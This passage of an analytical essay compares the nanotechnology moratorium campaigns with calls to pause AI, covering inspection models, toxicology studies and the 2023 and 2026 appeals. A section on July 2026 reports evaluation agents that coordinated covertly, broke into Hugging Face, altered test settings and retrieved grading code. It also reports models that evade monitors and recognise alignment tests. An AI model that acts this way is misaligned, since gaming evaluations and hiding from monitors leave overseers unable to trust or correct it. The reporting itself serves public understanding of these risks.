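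5. With less time to respond, inspectors have to be quicker. If they would uncover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, their chance of doing so within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). To keep that chance at the required 32%, *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*.
6. Faster detection costs more, and neither country will pay more than it gains from the agreement. In the example, that limit is reached when the response time falls to 6.9 months, in month 19 of the pause.

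| Months into the pause | Response time (months) | Average time in which inspectors must find cheating (months) | Value of cooperating after paying for inspection | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 | 1.0 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 | 1.0 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 | 1.0 |

By month 24, both countries would rather race than pay for the inspectors, even though neither has cheated and the visible gap between them has not changed.

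Several terms would make the agreement last longer. Halving the cost of inspection extends it from month 19 to about month 32. If both countries do the same amount of safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes safer and therefore worth more, and the agreement lasts to month 25. Being ready to restart quickly also helps, since a one-month delay in restarting would end the agreement at month 15. Faster growth in computing power shortens the agreement (to month 11 if computing power doubles every three months), so a limit on making new chips should lengthen it. Negotiators could also schedule the restart before the response time gets too short, or require faster detection each year.

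Even so, the extensions are much shorter than the pauses some planners have in mind. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A", which prompted the paper, would have the two countries pause for five years.

The dates are not very reliable because they depend on invented values for survival, control and the cost of inspection. Gan also assumes that inspectors' findings are always true and public, that a country that starts cheating cannot stop, and that being overtaken during the pause counts as defeat. The last assumption is questionable because, in Gan's own simulation, a leader that observed a 36-month pause without responding to the follower's cheating would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Being overtaken would be disastrous only if the follower could use a temporary lead to do something decisive.

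Inspection that is enough to deter a government may also not be enough to stop it. At the minimum level of inspection, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% at the start of the pause would take about three and a half times as much inspection as either country is willing to fund. The minimum level would deter a government that weighed the odds correctly, but it might not deter one that misjudged them.

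The direction of the result depends less on the assumptions than the dates do. As long as computing power grows while the models stay frozen, a secret programme gets faster every month. Gan also tried a version in which AI takes twice as long to develop at full speed, and the date the agreement ended moved by less than a week.

### Fewer rivals and higher stakes

Having fewer leading competitors should make an agreement easier. Thirty governments form 435 pairs that might disagree, compared with a single pair when there are only two governments. Two governments can also negotiate specific terms and inspect each other, which is hard to imagine among everybody who could afford a nanotube furnace. In this respect, AI is better suited to an agreement than nanotechnology was, at least until cheaper training brings in more competitors.

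When only two countries are competing, one successful cheat can decide the outcome, and the risk is greater if they are closely matched. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up. At Gan's baseline cost of inspection, such rivals could not begin an agreement, though halving that cost would make one possible.

A lopsided contest has a different problem, because a mutual pause keeps the weaker country in second place. If the leader expects 55% of the control in a race rather than 50%, the follower gains less from cooperating and the agreement ends in month 11. At 60%, it ends in month 3. This complicates Amodei's combination of export controls and coordination. The controls hold back China's computing power, which gives the United States longer to respond to cheating, but they may also give China less reason to sign.

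Higher stakes can make agreement harder or easier, depending on what is at stake. Doubling the value of sole control in Gan's formulas, from 4 to 8, gives countries more reason to cheat. The required chance of catching a cheat rises from 32% to 50%, and the agreement lasts only to about month 11. Raising the shared danger of a race from 40% to 50% instead gives countries more reason to cooperate, which lowers the required chance and extends the agreement to about month 28.

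The pattern no longer holds when the danger is extreme. If the risk is above 53%, a country that discovered cheating would rather stay paused than restart, so its rival could cheat without fear of setting off a race. When Gan uses the model's own 80% risk, the agreement cannot begin until both countries have spent six months on safety research anyway. That research makes a race survivable enough that the threat to restart becomes believable. The agreement then lasts only until month 10.

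Nanotechnology offered governments modest gains, and the products on sale posed modest dangers, so governments had little reason to compete over it or to cooperate against its risks. With AI, both the potential gains and the dangers are much larger. Trump and Bessent explain American policy mostly in terms of the gains, and that emphasis makes an agreement hardest to reach.

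## Does a call built on dangers not yet seen fail for that reason?

Leaders find it easier to stress a technology's benefits while its worst dangers are only predictions. Nobody has seen grey goo or an AI takeover, and opponents of both campaigns have emphasized that. But each campaign also pointed to much more immediate harms.

### Particles and goo in one report

The ETC Group's first demand, in July 2002, concerned only nanomaterials. Six months later, in *The Big Down*, the group called nanoparticles the first of four "steps down" towards control of all matter. The later steps were structures assembled from particles, molecular manufacturing, and hybrids of living and non-living material.

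In its discussion of molecular manufacturing, ETC Group quoted Drexler's arithmetic for grey goo. One machine copies itself in 1,000 seconds, then both copy themselves in the next 1,000, and so on. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 68 billion machines, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that somebody can build the first machine and that the machines never run short of energy or suitable atoms.

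The report described other disasters too. In "green goo", living things altered to do industrial work keep reproducing. In another scenario, "super machines" that manage complex human systems either take over the world or leave a corporate elite in charge of it. That scenario filled a few lines of a chart in 2003, but many people who want to pause AI now fear something similar.

Feder's *From Nanotechnology's Sidelines, One More Warning* (2003) reported that Pat Mooney was not particularly worried about grey goo. He was more afraid of green goo, and of what artificial particles might do as they built up in people and other living things. ETC Group's *Green Goo* (2003) called grey goo a plausible outcome but a "possibly diversionary" image.

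Press coverage blurred this distinction. Phillips (2003) explained that the group was more worried about green goo, but the article's headline was *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers*. He also described Joy's scenario as hordes of "mutant nanoparticles", though Joy had written about self-copying machines. A hurried reader could have confused the nanoparticles in sunscreen with machines that might consume the planet.

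### What toxicologists knew

In 2002 only one published study had examined whether carbon nanotubes were toxic. ETC Group recounted that researchers in Warsaw put nanotubes into the windpipes of guinea pigs and concluded after four weeks that working with nanotubes was unlikely to endanger health. Vicki Colvin, who directed a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, wrote that she and her colleagues were "stunned" to find no toxicology studies devoted to synthetic nanomaterials in a field with more than 12,000 citations a year.

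Two larger studies followed, one at NASA and one at the chemical company DuPont. Researchers presented both in March 2003 and published them in January 2004. Both teams put a single dose of nanotubes in liquid into animals' windpipes and later examined the lungs. They gave other animals either quartz, a dust known to cause lung disease in workers, or materials they expected to be fairly harmless.

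In *Toxicity of Carbon Nanotubes in the Lungs of Mice*, a draft of the NASA study, Lam, James and colleagues (2002) tested three nanotube products in groups of four or five mice. They found granulomas, small clumps of immune cells that form around material the body cannot clear. A purified product with only 2% iron also caused granulomas, which suggested that the tubes themselves were to blame rather than metal left over from the catalyst.

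The DuPont team, led by David Warheit, found granulomas in rats as well but was much less alarmed.

| | NASA, mice | DuPont, rats |
|---|---|---|
| Dose per kg of body weight | About 3 or 17 mg | 1 or 5 mg |
| Time of examination | 7 and 90 days | From 24 hours to 3 months |
| Deaths | 5 of 9 at the high dose of a product containing nickel; none from the other two | About 15% at the high dose, because the material blocked their airways |
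| Effect of dose | More damage at the higher dose | No clear pattern |
| Change over time | Generally worse by 90 days | No worsening after one month |
| Researchers' conclusion | Nanotubes in the lung can be more toxic than quartz | Uncertain until animals have inhaled the material |

The results conflict less than they appear to. Relative to body weight, NASA's high dose was more than three times DuPont's. The teams also used different animals, mice at NASA and rats at DuPont, and different nanotubes. The two papers were published with a commentary, *Health and Environmental Impact of Nanotechnology*, by Dreher, a toxicologist at the US Environmental Protection Agency. Dreher noted that DuPont's rats had granulomas without the continuing inflammation that quartz causes, and thought this suggested that nanotubes might injure lungs in a new way.

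Neither study showed how much nanotube dust a worker would breathe in. Lam and colleagues estimated that a mouse breathing air with 5 milligrams of nanotube dust per cubic metre for eight hours a day would build up their high dose in about 17 days, if its lungs cleared none of it. That concentration was the legal limit for fine synthetic graphite dust in American workplaces, and a leading manufacturer then classified its nanotubes as synthetic graphite. But nanotubes tend to clump, and gentle shaking released few particles small enough to inhale. The evidence was therefore good enough to reject the graphite limit for nanotubes, but it did not show that anyone was ill.

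Evidence on other particles was thinner. *An Update Report on the Biosafety and Potential Toxicity of Fullerene-Based Nanomaterials* describes a 2004 study by Eva Oberdörster in which young largemouth bass suffered significant damage to fats in the brain after 48 hours in water containing 0.5 parts per million of buckyballs. The ETC Group had also asked Vyvyan Howard, a pathologist at the University of Liverpool, to review 27 studies of very small particles. According to a news story reposted in Slashdot's *Nanoscale Particles A Health Hazard?*, he concluded that a particle's size mattered much more than its material.

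Sunscreen worried Colvin less. She said she used it even though, as far as she knew, nobody had tested the nanoparticles in it. She expected diseases of this kind to appear in heavily exposed workers.

The case about particles also depended on a danger that nobody had seen in people. Its advantages over the case about grey goo were that the particles existed and that a laboratory could learn more about them from a 90-day study in mice.

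### Drexler against Smalley

Scientists could not test grey goo in the same way, so they argued about whether chemistry allowed it. In 2001 Richard Smalley, a Rice chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckyballs, wrote that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world". He thought a machine would need many tiny fingers to control every atom around a chemical reaction, but that the fingers would be too fat to fit and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build other molecules. In *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley answered that the cell's machines need water and cannot make things like steel or silicon chips. Drexler said his machines would work without water, by holding reactive molecules in the right positions.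 Neither man persuaded the other, and Smalley ended by accusing Drexler of scaring children.

Smalley's argument gave governments a reason to ignore grey goo, but it did not show that a ban on molecular manufacturing would do harm, because if he was right, the ban would have stopped something that could never work. A ban would have given up a great deal if Drexler was right, but then the danger would also have deserved serious attention. Reynolds's comparison with faster-than-light travel has the same limitation, because it shows only that a ban would be pointless for now.

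By 2004 Drexler also thought people were worrying about the wrong thing. In a paper with Chris Phoenix, he argued that a molecular factory would not need free-roaming machines that copied themselves, so people could build one without risking accidental grey goo. Somebody might still build such machines on purpose. He told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

British scientists were firmer. Many of the 42 scientists and engineers at a workshop for the British study thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). Some also wanted more study of the hazards of nanotubes and other nanoparticles. In their final report in July 2004, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering said they had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature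 that such machines were possible, and no interest from mainstream scientists or industry in developing them.

### How much did the remote fears cost the campaign?

The speculative dangers in *The Big Down* gave officials an easy way to dismiss it. Mike Roco, who led the American government's nanotechnology programme, told Semiconductor Digest that 90% of the paper was real material, with something "disconnected" attached. He also said there was no proof that nanotechnology would lead to a catastrophe. The lack of proof is a fair answer to warnings about grey goo, but a poor one to the complaint that nobody had tested the particles.

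Researchers who worked on the particles were more careful. Feder reported that Kevin Ausman of Rice credited the ETC Group with being the first non-scientific organisation to address the particles' toxicity, but was dismayed that it also warned of green goo, which he regarded as science fiction. Colvin similarly told Phillips that self-replicating machines were nothing to worry about, but that the group had raised valid concerns about releasing nanomaterials into the environment.

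The remote fears clearly did the group some harm, but they do not explain why the moratorium on particles failed, because people who accepted the concerns about particles did not want one either. Colvin wanted about 10% of nanotechnology spending to go to toxicology. Roco and others told Feder that a halt to research would make it harder to understand the particles, including natural ones that already existed. This objection would have been just as strong if nobody had written about goo. It was also much stronger against the halt to research that Feder described than against the group's original demand, which would not have restricted laboratories.

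### Did the AI letter distract from present harms?

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 drew a related complaint, but from people who wanted more regulation. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell warned about the dangers of large language models. Within days, the four replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored what companies were already doing, which included exploiting workers, taking people's data, flooding the internet with synthetic text and images, and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted rules on transparency and accountability.

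The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded to each danger in the letter with a present problem. They worried about people relying on inaccurate tools rather than machines flooding information channels with propaganda. On the automation of all jobs, they pointed instead to companies that profited from artists' work without paying for it. They feared security flaws in chatbots connected to people's email and other personal data, rather than a loss of control of civilisation. They thought the letter made these problems harder to solve by distracting from them.

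Many signatories shared those concerns. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and spoke to 21 of them. A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. They worried about misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and concentrated power. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause. One, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Those who replied may not be typical, but their answers show that not all the letter's supporters were thinking about extinction.

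Critics could still be right about how warnings of catastrophic risk affect everyone else. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then reported how much various dangers worried them.

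Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Participants worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe, whatever they had read. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

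*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in taking the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments measured what people worried about soon after reading some headlines, not how a legislature with time for one AI bill chooses its subject or how a newspaper chooses its front page. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint was largely about the attention of institutions like these. The results are still good evidence against the claim that ordinary readers get distracted.

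Campaigners may also convince people of a danger without getting them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action. They think people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. Some of them work for advocacy and communications organisations, so they know the practical problem well but also have a stake in the conclusion.

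Their advice suits a campaign for rules on chatbots or employment better than a campaign for a pause. Someone who fears for their job may want retraining or a tax on automation, and neither requires a laboratory to stop training models. The ETC Group faced a similar difficulty because evidence that nanotubes harm lungs is also an argument for masks and ventilation.

### What happened in July 2026

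Since then, AI systems have done some of what the letter warned about. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation of AI agents, which are models that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

METR investigated the attack and published its findings the next month. About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. OpenAI also disclosed that on 19 July five agents built on the work of others to run commands on its own research computers, change the evaluation's settings and retrieve private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a warning shot.

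In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that people are also losing one of their best ways to supervise such systems. Developers now rely heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The institute found that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without writing any reasoning out, and that they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When it told models to break out of weak simulated enclosures, recent ones got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than older ones did.

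Two of the 2023 concerns are therefore no longer hypothetical. Large numbers of agents can coordinate in ways their developer did not intend and attack a company that had nothing to do with the test. The agents may also be less separated from one another than the developer thinks.

This evidence doesn't show that a catastrophe is coming. The agents were taking a hacking test, so their skill at hacking was expected, though their choice of target wasn't. Trying to find out how a test is scored is very different from trying to take power, though a more capable system with the same habit could do much more damage. People also discovered and investigated the attack within weeks, which they might not manage with a system that could hide its actions. The models in the institute's escape tests were following instructions, so the results show what they can do, not what they would do unprompted.

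Molecular manufacturing never had a comparable event, which would have required a machine that copied itself where its makers did not want it to. The closest examples in *The Big Down* were laboratory achievements. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built three-legged robots 32 millimetres high that could position themselves very precisely but could not copy themselves. A team at Cornell had attached a tiny metal propeller to a protein motor from a bacterium and made it turn eight times a second. These were at most possible components of a dangerous machine.

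Nanomaterials seemed to have caused harm in March 2006, when about 100 people in Germany reported breathing problems after using a bathroom sealant spray called Magic Nano. Some went to hospital with fluid in their lungs, and the ETC Group renewed its call for a moratorium. German officials then found that the spray contained no nanoparticles. The makers had apparently used "nano" in the name only because they liked the word.

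### Must a call wait for a disaster?

Phillip Isola, an MIT computer scientist who signed the 2023 letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that many people take the pragmatic view that "you need the first catastrophe to regulate it". Benjamin Rosman, another signatory, replied in effect that this works only if people survive the first catastrophe. Developers normally release software, see what goes wrong and fix it, but he thought that with AI there might be "only one shot at getting something right".

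The ETC Group's answer was the precautionary principle. In the group's version, governments should act against serious harm before scientists are certain of it, and people who promote a technology have to show that it is safe. But the principle doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and a government that applied it to every imaginable harm would stop nearly everything.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a danger is real, and a halt costs 1 unit. A government can halt now, or wait for a smaller accident and halt then. If the danger is real, a useful warning arrives in time with probability *w*. Otherwise the government suffers a loss *L*. The expected cost of waiting is

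0.05 × [*w* × 1 + (1 − *w*) × *L*]

Halting now costs 1, so it is the better choice if *L* is larger than the figure in this table.

| Chance of a timely warning | How many times the cost of a halt the loss must be |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20 |
| 50% | 39 |
| 90% | 191 |
| 99% | 1,901 |

The numbers are only illustrative, because the calculation assumes that the warning itself does little damage and that a halt removes the danger. But they show that whether a warning would come in time matters more than whether anyone has seen the danger yet.

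Grey goo would probably have come with plenty of warning. Somebody would first have had to build an assembler, then one that could copy itself, then one that could do so from ordinary materials, and each step would have been widely reported. Waiting was in one way riskier with nanotubes. If they acted like asbestos, which can take decades to cause disease, factories might have exposed a whole generation of workers before anyone fell ill. Animal tests partly solved that problem by giving a warning within months. On this reasoning, the ETC Group had a much stronger case for acting early on particles than on molecular manufacturing.

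With AI, one warning has already arrived, which supports the view that there would be time to learn from smaller failures. Future warnings may be harder to interpret. The UK institute found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in a test of its alignment. A model may behave better when it suspects a test, so good results become weaker evidence of safety. If models also reveal less of their reasoning, people could miss the smaller failures they expect to learn from.

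The calculation also assumes that a government halts once the warning comes. Amodei cited the July attack among his reasons for slowing down, and in November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In 2023, nobody could have shown a court a particular break-in with a victim and a date. But no government has ordered a general pause. If governments don't act on warnings, the chance of a useful one is effectively zero, and the case for waiting is the weakest in the table.

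## Does it matter who asks for the pause?

A government is more likely to act on a warning if it trusts the people who give it. People inside a field can have that trust because officials assume they understand the subject. They may also have unpublished information about the risk. Some run laboratories and can order the work there to stop.

Few people have credibility within the field, first-hand information and the power to carry out a pause. A retired professor may be highly credible without having seen the newest models, and an engineer who sees alarming test results every day usually can't cancel a training run. The nanotechnology campaigners had little credibility within the field, only second-hand information and no power to stop the research themselves. By late 2026, some of the people asking for slower AI development had all three, but they were asking for less than the outsiders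 were.

### Seven employees and a reputation

In early 2003 the ETC Group had seven employees, in Winnipeg, Mexico City, Oxford and a small town in North Carolina. Feder put its annual budget at roughly $525,000, most of it from donors such as the Rockefeller Foundation. The American government's nanotechnology budget request for that year was more than 1,300 times as large. Pat Mooney, the group's director, had dropped out of high school, made his career in rural development and had no research credentials in nanotechnology.

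In the 1990s ETC had campaigned against Monsanto and other chemical companies over crops genetically modified to produce sterile seeds, and had won a reputation for stirring up controversy. That reputation led reporters to cover an 80-page manifesto they might otherwise have ignored, but it also made the group easy to dismiss. Mike Roco, who led the American programme, told Feder that ETC was "nonscientific" and "a group that fights against technology".

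Roco also gave a more substantial reply, telling Semiconductor Digest that the United States had developed its programme through a deliberate process because of the implications for society, and that his organisation and its counterparts abroad were already dealing with the concerns. He may have believed this, but he was also defending a programme he ran. Anyone who suspects insiders of self-interest when they ask for a slowdown has as much reason to suspect it when they say none is needed.

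ETC got much of its information about the risk from scientists who did not share its conclusions, including those at Rice University. Kevin Ausman of Rice complained in August 2002 that the group had picked out some of the researchers' points and left out the scientific basis for them.

Bill Joy was much harder to dismiss as a crank. But he was a computer scientist who relied on physicists for his view of nanotechnology, and he didn't run a laboratory building molecular machines that he could have closed.

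The people who knew most about molecular manufacturing and took it most seriously did not want a halt. Christine Peterson was president of the Foresight Institute, which she had founded with Eric Drexler and others to prepare for the technology. She told Feder that Mooney was "a sincere, smart man" and that making fun of him was a mistake. But she had questioned his strategy of calling for a moratorium, and she recalled him answering, "It gets people's attention."

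The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology agreed with many of ETC's points. Its research director, Chris Phoenix, said the first thing he and his colleagues had learned about the policy problem was that "simple solutions won't work". They thought it was too early to recommend specific actions on molecular manufacturing and believed precautions could protect people while development went ahead.

This hurt the campaign more than Roco's scorn did. An official considering a ban on molecular manufacturing could ask the people who most firmly expected it to work, and they would advise against a ban. Both groups also hoped for great benefits from the technology, so they were not neutral. They also could not have halted the trade in nanoparticles, because more than a hundred companies ran it, and none of those companies called for a moratorium.

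### Why experts signed the 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute tried to avoid ETC's credibility problem. Weeks before it published its call for a six-month pause, it personally approached hundreds of leading researchers and people in industry. Two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, surveyed early signatories, writing to the first hundred with public email addresses and to nearly all those from MIT. The 37 who contributed ranged from retired academics to chief executives.

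Few of them expected a pause, but they hoped to influence one of three audiences:

- **Developers.** Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Alessandro Perilli, who runs a research firm, doubted that anyone close to building human-level AI would let researchers or ethicists get in the way.
- **Regulators.** "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," said Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics.
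- **The public.** Joe Kwon, an AI researcher, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but signed because the prominent names gave it a chance of public impact.

Mooney had given Peterson much the same reason for his moratorium. It is a respectable reason to sign a letter, but it makes the signatures weaker evidence that experts wanted that particular halt. Several of these people would have said no if a government had asked them whether to order a six-month pause. But everyone Struckman and Kupiec heard from thought AI was developing too fast, and nobody wanted to leave it entirely to the free market. Their study was a course paper, though the interviewees approved how it represented them.

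Some prominent researchers did not sign, for very different reasons, so a missing signature is weak evidence of what someone believed, especially if they worked for an AI company. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on the methods behind modern AI, but only Bengio signed. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said he disagreed with the letter's premise. Hinton stayed silent until he left Google a few weeks later, and explained that he had not wanted to criticise the company while he worked there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superintelligence for two decades, refused because he thought the letter's demands were too weak.

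Most of the signatories could not have carried out the pause themselves, because only a few companies could train a system more powerful than GPT-4. The letter was largely an appeal to those companies from people outside them.

### The people who build the models

That changed in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier*, which came from 1,171 people who called themselves employees. Some were senior leaders, including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders at Anthropic.

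People in these jobs see models and test results before anyone outside does. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, wrote that the recent pace of progress had shocked him even after three years of evaluating what AI can do. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" in which nobody was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. They commented in a personal capacity, so their statements did not commit their employers.

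Two months later the heads of the companies joined in. In the second week of September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both of "gambling with our lives". A few days after that, Amodei published his essay on pacing. Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the details needed refining but said the "direction is correct".

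Nanotechnology had no equivalent. An equivalent would have been Roco, DuPont and the leading nanotube makers all announcing in the same week that their field was moving too fast.

Yet these men were asking for help with something they could in theory have done at any time, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) pointed out. The article lists the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI had put off its sale for the year. Altman did say that his company need not wait for a new law or an exemption from competition law to work on safety.

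| Who asked | Technical credibility | Information about the risk | Power to comply | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETC Group, 2002–04 | Low | Second-hand | None | Halt to new nanomaterials, later also in laboratories |
| Bill Joy, 2000 | High, but in computing | Second-hand | None | Relinquishment |
| Most early signatories, 2023 | High | Mostly public | None | Six-month pause |
| Company employees, July 2026 | High | Extensive | Only the most senior | Tools for slowing down |
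| Company heads, September 2026 | High | Extensive | Over their own companies | Slower progress |

The people most able to comply with a pause asked for the least. They may know more and have concluded that a pause is unnecessary, or they may ask for less because they would bear the burden, and the pattern fits both explanations.

### The case for suspicion

The crudest charge is that warnings of catastrophe are advertising. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) writes that Anthropic already has a marketing department and that "it is called 'existential risk'". On this view, warning that a product might take over the world persuades businesses that it is good enough to answer their customers' emails.

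Trent also thinks that the word "frontier" works "like a moat". Rules can protect large companies in this way, because many compliance costs are fixed. If audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion. A large company can therefore gain by supporting a rule that costs it money, because the rule costs smaller competitors a larger share of their revenue.

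Amodei answers that Anthropic has tried to exempt companies too small to build frontier models. He points to two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, that apply certain provisions only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden.

A speed limit could protect the leading company even if compliance cost nothing, because when everyone slows down equally, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. But a company that is behind also has a motive, since it can catch up if the leader stops. Musk signed the 2023 letter in the same month that he incorporated his AI company, xAI. If self-interest can explain support from both leaders and latecomers, a company's support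 for a slowdown is poor evidence of a selfish motive. The details of its proposal are better evidence, particularly who would have to stop and who would check compliance.

Karpf's main objection applies even if nobody is lying. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make the dangers worse, but argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned. Karpf observes that Amodei was worried enough to write the essay but not to delay Anthropic's sale of shares, which went ahead in November. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026), Noah similarly would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI, though he thinks Trump is a fool to say that AI needs no regulation.

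Karpf also attacks the comparison between Anthropic's outside evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, but an evaluator invited in by a company has no such power.

The first results partly support his view. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.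 That reason is both commercial and about safety, and an outsider can't tell which mattered more.

Still, METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The public learned that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) summarised the finding. Only insiders had known this before. Readers have to trust METR's account, but that is better than having to trust Anthropic's.

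### The case for believing them

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, thinks the stories about hidden commercial motives are "clearly false". He offers several kinds of evidence:

- Researchers without a stake in the companies are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power.
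- Some people have given up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions.
- Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and when he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said publicly that he feared an arms race and hoped to get rival organisations to cooperate.

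LeCun now runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. His belief is at least as convenient for the head of an AI company as Amodei's is.

This is strong evidence against the claim that the fear is invented. It is a much weaker answer to Karpf, because an executive who is sincerely afraid can still design rules that suit his company, perhaps without noticing. What Anthropic has done against its own interests is more useful evidence on that question.

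Anthropic has admitted evaluators, postponed its next training run by at least six weeks and adopted the 14-day wait. According to The Straits Times, it has also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months means three, the delay could use up nearly half of a company's lead. No rule required Anthropic to postpone the run, and its competitors did not have to do the same.

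The company did benefit, however. It moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, which protects the public but also protects the company's most valuable property from thieves.

Amodei's position on state laws is also hard to explain as a simple plot. Lotz quotes him as arguing that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. A company that wanted weak rules would normally prefer a federal law that overrides stricter state ones.

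These steps make it hard to dismiss the warnings as pure marketing. They also show roughly how far a company will go alone. Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone, and The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

Häggström finds this indefensible. He argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. He belongs to a camp that wants the companies to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Alexander opposed that proposal in an exchange of essays this autumn.

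Amodei thinks he can do more good by continuing to compete. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Soon after Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI made the same promise, which is at least consistent with his account. But he concedes that leading speeds up the whole field and that this influence works best for the leading company, so anyone who accepts his argument has a reason never to stop first.

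### What outsiders can still do

People outside the companies can make demands that would close the companies, or at least stop them from building frontier models. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed the permanent ban on superintelligence, and a non-profit proposed the treaty that might last decades. Insiders' proposals look moderate partly by comparison with these.

Outsiders can also sue, as four non-profits did in November to freeze frontier AI development. They cited company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal. ETC could never have done this, because no nanotechnology executive had warned that his own products might end civilisation. Insiders who speak more candidly about the danger give more evidence to people who want to go further than they do.

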